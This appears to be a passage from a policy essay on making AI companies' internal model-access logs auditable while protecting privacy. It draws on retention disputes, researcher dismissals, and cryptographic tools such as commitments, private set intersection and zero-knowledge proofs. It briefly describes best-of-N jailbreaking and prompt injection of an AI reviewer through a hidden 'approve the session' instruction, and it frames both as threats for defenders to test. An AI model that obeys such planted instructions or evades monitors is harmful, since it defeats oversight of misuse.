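In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversations and concealing for two years that it had tools to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI denied violating a preservation order or misrepresenting what it could search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). On 2 November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge would decide the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).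 A tamper-evident log of hashes could have narrowed the argument about deletion, because it would show which conversations had existed and when OpenAI removed them, without containing any of them.

### Zero data retention for the strongest models

When Anthropic began reviewing its retention rules in February 2026, it warned that offering zero data retention to every customer would greatly hamper misuse detection. In May it decided against a new public goal. But from 9 June it kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models, the Mythos class, for 30 days, even for customers with zero data retention, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*.

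Its reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. A filter that judges each request separately and then discards it can't detect the pattern. Anthropic let a small group of reviewers read a conversation only if its systems had flagged the conversation for serious harm or the customer had asked. Each time they read one, an entry was added to a log they could not alter or suppress.

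Anthropic had predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the policy, and some complained on social media (Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). In August OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention for its own frontier models. In September Anthropic announced a replacement and gave eligible customers zero retention on two Mythos-class models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, until the replacement was ready (Anthropic, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). So for some weeks Anthropic gave up monitoring across those customers' requests, though it had called such monitoring necessary in June.

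According to Metz, an early version of the replacement came out on 23 November. Customers must still keep their conversations for 30 days, but can do so in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software periodically scans the stored conversations. If it finds signs of a sophisticated attack, it sends the customer a detailed alert and also alerts Anthropic, which can't read the conversations.

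This arrangement seems good for a bank worried about a thief using its account, but it works badly if the person misusing the model runs the customer organisation. A police chief could ignore alerts sent to their department, and Anthropic could ask for an explanation but not check the answer. For government customers, the contract could require that each alert also go to an inspector general.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

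On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used a new technique that made it stronger but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI investigated the leak, and its security team asked three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. The company suspected them of passing secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Some of the three had set their Signal chats with him to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*).

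OpenAI says its investigation found that the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved Signal for such use, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

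The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. The researchers say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He wrote, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He also calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

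Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the messages that might have cleared or incriminated the researchers are gone.

Wang's case also shows how easily an access record can mislead. She says the company told her she was losing her job for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked nearly a year earlier to have that access removed. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. A mailbox log would show that Wang had opened the message, but it would support her explanation only if it also recorded her request to have the access removed.

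Korbak says colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worries that they "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both have an interest in saying so, but the fear is plausible whatever the reason for the dismissals. This fear matters a great deal for an access log, because an engineer who helped set up an executive's unlogged account is the person most likely to reveal it. She may well keep quiet if her managers can search the log for everyone who opened the relevant files before the auditor asked about them.

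A company could reduce this risk by requiring an outside key holder to consent before anyone searches the log for a named employee, and by logging the search. It could also give staff written rules on what they may tell auditors, as Korbak wants, and a channel to auditors that managers can't read. Even with these protections, a company could still ask to see an employee's phone.

### Hiding a field with a salted commitment

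The simplest way to protect users is to store only metadata, such as the person, model, time and computing power used. But metadata can be sensitive too. An entry showing that the legal department used an unreleased model for a "merger" could move a share price if it leaked. A company might therefore replace the declared purpose with its hash.

Hashing the purpose hides almost nothing if staff choose it from a short list. If the list has 20 options, anyone who sees the hash can compute the hashes of all 20 and look for a match. Combining the purpose with a four-digit employee number before hashing gives 20 × 10,000 = 200,000 possibilities, and a laptop that computes a million hashes a second can try them all in a fifth of a second.

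The remedy is a *salt*, a long random number that the program adds before hashing:

commitment = H(salt ‖ purpose)

A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10¹⁹ years. To open the commitment later, the company reveals the salt and the purpose, and the auditor recomputes the hash. The company can't claim a different purpose, because the hash would not match.

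Each entry needs a fresh salt, or two sessions with the same purpose would have the same hash. The salts must also be preserved, because an executive who deletes the salt for an awkward entry has in effect deleted the purpose. The log custodian should therefore hold an encrypted copy of each salt, and an auditor should treat a commitment that nobody can open as a failed check.

### Showing part of an entry

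*Selective disclosure* extends this to the whole entry. The company commits to each of the eight fields separately, with its own salt, and puts the commitments at the bottom of a small Merkle tree. To show an auditor the safeguards field, the company sends that field, its salt and three hashes. The auditor can then confirm that "refusals off" was in the original entry without learning who ran the session or why.

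Anthropic already gives some customers a similar log, although it records staff reading customers' conversations rather than staff using models. Its *Access Transparency* describes an append-only, signed log, still in beta, with inclusion and consistency proofs that customers can check on their own machines. When an Anthropic employee views a customer's conversation, the customer learns the time, the employee's department, a reason code and the message's identifier. The customer can look up that identifier in its own records to find the request the employee read.

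Anthropic does not disclose the employee's identity, even as a code. This protects staff, but a customer that sees ten views can't tell whether they came from one person or ten. Giving each employee a random code would show which views came from the same person without naming anyone. Entries can take two business days to arrive, and the log leaves out Anthropic's automated systems, its consumer products and the versions of Claude that Amazon and Google operate. It would also miss any view made through an internal tool that wasn't set up to report it.

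### Summaries that hide individuals

An AI system can read many conversations and report only the kinds of use it finds, as Anthropic's Clio does. One model summarises each conversation, a program groups similar summaries, and another model writes a description of each group that leaves out private details. Clio then discards groups that involve too few people and checks the remaining descriptions for anything identifying.

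Tamkin and colleagues (2024) tested Clio on about 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also reported that private details were very rare by the final stage of processing. These are good results for a system meant to describe general use, though Anthropic tested its own tool and generated the conversations with its own models.

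They don't show that Clio could find a corrupt insider, and its privacy rules would make that harder. Anthropic says minimum group sizes keep the results from revealing information about individuals or small groups of customers. Suppose a company used a similar system on its staff and discarded any group of fewer than 50 people. If only a dozen executives were planning a campaign against journalists, the summary would leave them out. Lowering the threshold to one would reveal them, but it would also expose everyone else with an unusual problem. Anthropic has said that it can trace Clio's results back to accounts when it uses the system for safety investigations, which makes the results more useful but less private.

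Summaries are suited instead to checking whether declared purposes match the work. If a tenth of sessions labelled "network testing" turn out to be about drafting emails, the company needs better labels or better training, and it can learn this without anyone reading a particular employee's messages.

### Comparing two lists without showing them

An auditor may need to know whether two organisations' records match when neither wants to show its list to the other. A cloud provider, for example, has a list of the jobs a developer ran on its machines, and the developer has a list of the jobs in its access log. *Private set intersection* lets the provider learn which jobs are on both lists without seeing the rest of the developer's list. Any other job on the provider's list is missing from the log.

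One common method works because raising a number to two powers gives the same result in either order. In this toy version, every result is the remainder after division by 23. The developer's secret power is 3 and the provider's is 5. The developer has logged jobs 2 and 5, and the provider has run jobs 2, 5 and 7.

| Job | Developer's list after power 3 | Then after power 5 | Provider's list after power 5 | Then after power 3 |
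|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 19 | 20 | 19 |
| 7 | not on the list | – | 17 | 14 |

The developer sends 8 and 10, and the provider turns them into 16 and 19. The provider sends 9, 20 and 17, and the developer returns 16, 19 and 14 in the same order. The provider sees that 14 has no match, so job 7 is missing from the log. With numbers hundreds of digits long, neither side can work out the other's entries, but each learns how many the other has.

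The developer should have to publish the log's top hash before the comparison; otherwise it could add a missing job at the last minute. The basic method also assumes both sides enter their true lists. A provider that wanted to protect a large customer could leave job 7 off its own list.

The same method could help a journalist who would never know to search the log. A press association could compare a list of reporters' names with the names in executives' prompts to learn which appear in both. Many names would appear for innocent reasons, such as an upcoming interview, so a match could justify only asking a reviewer to look into it.

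### Proving that someone followed a rule

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a company wants to prove that the hidden purpose in an entry is on the approved list of 20 without revealing which one. It uses a type of commitment that lets it prove that two commitments hide the same value without opening either.

1. The company makes a new commitment to each of the 20 approved purposes and shuffles them.
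2. The auditor tosses a coin.
3. If it lands heads, the company opens all 20, and she checks that they are exactly the approved list.
4. If it lands tails, the company opens none of them, but proves that one of the 20 hides the same purpose as the entry.

She learns nothing about the entry from heads, and only a position in a shuffled list from tails. But if the entry's purpose is not approved, the company can prepare for only one of the two results, so it fails half the time. Its chance of passing 20 rounds, each with fresh commitments, is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Newer methods replace the rounds with a single short proof that anyone can check.

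A company could prove in this way that it followed more useful rules. For example, it could prove that every session with refusals off had an authoriser other than the user, and that the computing power used stayed within the approved limit. A false entry would still pass if it satisfied the rules.

### Secret surveillance orders

US courts face a similar conflict when they approve electronic surveillance. An order has to stay secret during an investigation, but many stay sealed long afterwards, and technology companies often can't tell users about them. One judge proposed publishing a cover sheet with a few facts about each order. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a system that could give the public stronger evidence while revealing less. Judges, investigators and companies post to a public ledger that nobody can rewrite.

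| Who posts | What they post | What the public can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A commitment to the order, with whatever facts the court agrees to publish | The order existed by that date, and nobody has changed it |
| Investigators | A commitment to their request to the company, with a zero-knowledge proof | The request is consistent with a judge's order |
| Company | A commitment to its response, with a zero-knowledge proof | The response is consistent with the request |

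The courts can choose how much each proof reveals. When the secrecy ends, the judge opens the commitment, and anyone can then check that the published order is the original.

Courts can also publish totals without revealing each judge's figures by using *secure multiparty computation*, in which several parties calculate a result from inputs they keep secret. Suppose three judges approved 4, 7 and 2 orders. Each judge splits his number into three random parts and sends one part to each of three servers.

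| Judge | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −7 | 3 | 4 |
| B | −2 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 1 | −5 | 2 |
| Sum | 12 | −1 | 2 | 13 |

Each server publishes only its column's sum, and the three sums add up to 13. A real system draws the parts from a huge range, so one part alone reveals nothing about the judge's number.

The work grows quickly if every judge's computer has to communicate with every other, since 900 judges make 404,550 pairs. Frankle and colleagues therefore followed the structure of the courts, with judges passing their parts up to the twelve regional appeals courts, which make only 66 pairs. They built prototypes and found that both the joint calculations and the proofs ran efficiently at the scale of the federal judiciary. Proofs of this kind are only a few hundred bytes long and take little computation to check, but producing one takes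 much more. Running such a system would also mean giving judges' offices new software and keys, and the cost of that can't be estimated from a prototype.

The public can't verify that every order reached the ledger. If a judge, an investigator and a company all left an order off it, no proof would fail. The main protection is the company's incentive to refuse a request that doesn't match a posted order, since complying could lead to user complaints or a lawsuit.

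An AI company could copy this almost directly. The head of testing would post a commitment to his approval, the test engineer one to her request, and whoever runs the machines one to the session. Outsiders could then check that each session stayed within its approval without knowing what it was for. But those three people work for the same company, so none of them has the same reason to refuse a session that lacks a posted approval. A cloud provider would be better placed to refuse if its contract required a posted approval before it ran a job.

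### An AI reviewer that releases only a verdict

These cryptographic methods compare one record with another, but they can't show whether a conversation was really about network testing. That requires reading the transcript. One option is to run an AI reviewer inside attested hardware, which lets outsiders confirm what software is running, and to release only the reviewer's verdict, such as "matches the declared purpose" or "needs review".

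OpenAI has built a similar system for customers called Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns of misuse across related conversations, according to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI receives only the type and severity of an alert. The customer sees the full alert and can choose to share the conversation to appeal. OpenAI began introducing the system in September and is also testing Private Inference, which uses isolated hardware to protect conversations while a model processes them, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). If a customer uses both, an automated reviewer could become the only part of OpenAI's safety system that examines the customer's requests.

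*Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on this problem, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Appeals are hard because somebody has to decide whether an alert was right without seeing what caused it.

False alarms make this worse. Suppose the reviewer reads 10,000 staff sessions, of which 10 are improper. If it catches nine of the 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it produces nine correct alerts and about 200 false ones. Only about 4% of the flagged sessions would be improper, so punishing anyone on the basis of a flag alone would be unjust. A person has to read the flagged transcripts, and the split key described earlier would let her do so one transcript at a time.

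Even a yes-or-no verdict can reveal private information. A company that could ask the reviewer any yes-or-no question could identify one employee among a million with 20 questions, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. It could use this method to find out which employee had discussed Signal or mentioned METR. The custodians should therefore fix the list of questions in advance, include it in the attested software and log every change to it.

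Users can also try to fool the reviewer. For example, an executive might paste in a document with a hidden instruction to approve the session. Testers can plant such attempts among genuine sessions and measure how many the reviewer misses. An AI company should report that figure to its auditors before relying on the reviewer's verdicts.

### Which fields would help a competitor

AI companies have secrets to protect. When Anthropic agreed to share information with METR, it excluded "model architectures", the internal designs of its models, because of the high risk of leaks. OpenAI's leak investigation also concerned a model's design. But an access log doesn't have to include any details of a model's design, so a company should have to justify keeping each field of the log secret.

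| Field | Value to a competitor | How to show it to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Some, for recruiting or for guessing who works on what | A random code for each person |
| Authoriser | Little | A random code, with proof that it differs from the user's |
| Model version | Some, because new builds reveal the pace of development | The hash of the weights, with internal names removed |
| Safeguards | Almost none | In full |
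| Computing power | Little for one session, a lot for totals | Ranges, or proof that it was within the limit |
| Declared purpose | High as free text, low as a broad category | The category, with the details in a commitment |
| Time | Little, though a burst of sessions may precede a release | The day, or the exact time after a delay |
| Transcript hash | None if salted | In full |

The safeguards field has the weakest claim to being a trade secret, because competitors already know that developers test models with refusals off. A hacker might want to know which employee has such a model, but replacing the employee's name with a code hides who it is.

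Cloud and AI companies already tell customers some comparable facts about their own staff. Anthropic discloses the time, department and reason when an employee reads a customer's conversation. Google Cloud discloses the time, action and reason, along with details such as the employee's location. These logs are less revealing than a record of research would be, because they concern customer support and safety reviews, but they show that companies can disclose who did what, in coded form, without revealing how their products work.

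Computing power deserves more protection than the other technical fields. If a rival knew how many chip-hours a session used and how many tokens it produced, it could estimate how much the model costs to run and, from that, guess its size. The total across a training cluster would reveal even more about the company's next model. An auditor needs those totals to find unlogged work, but the public doesn't. The auditor can report the size of any unexplained gap between the cluster's total and the logged total without publishing either figure.
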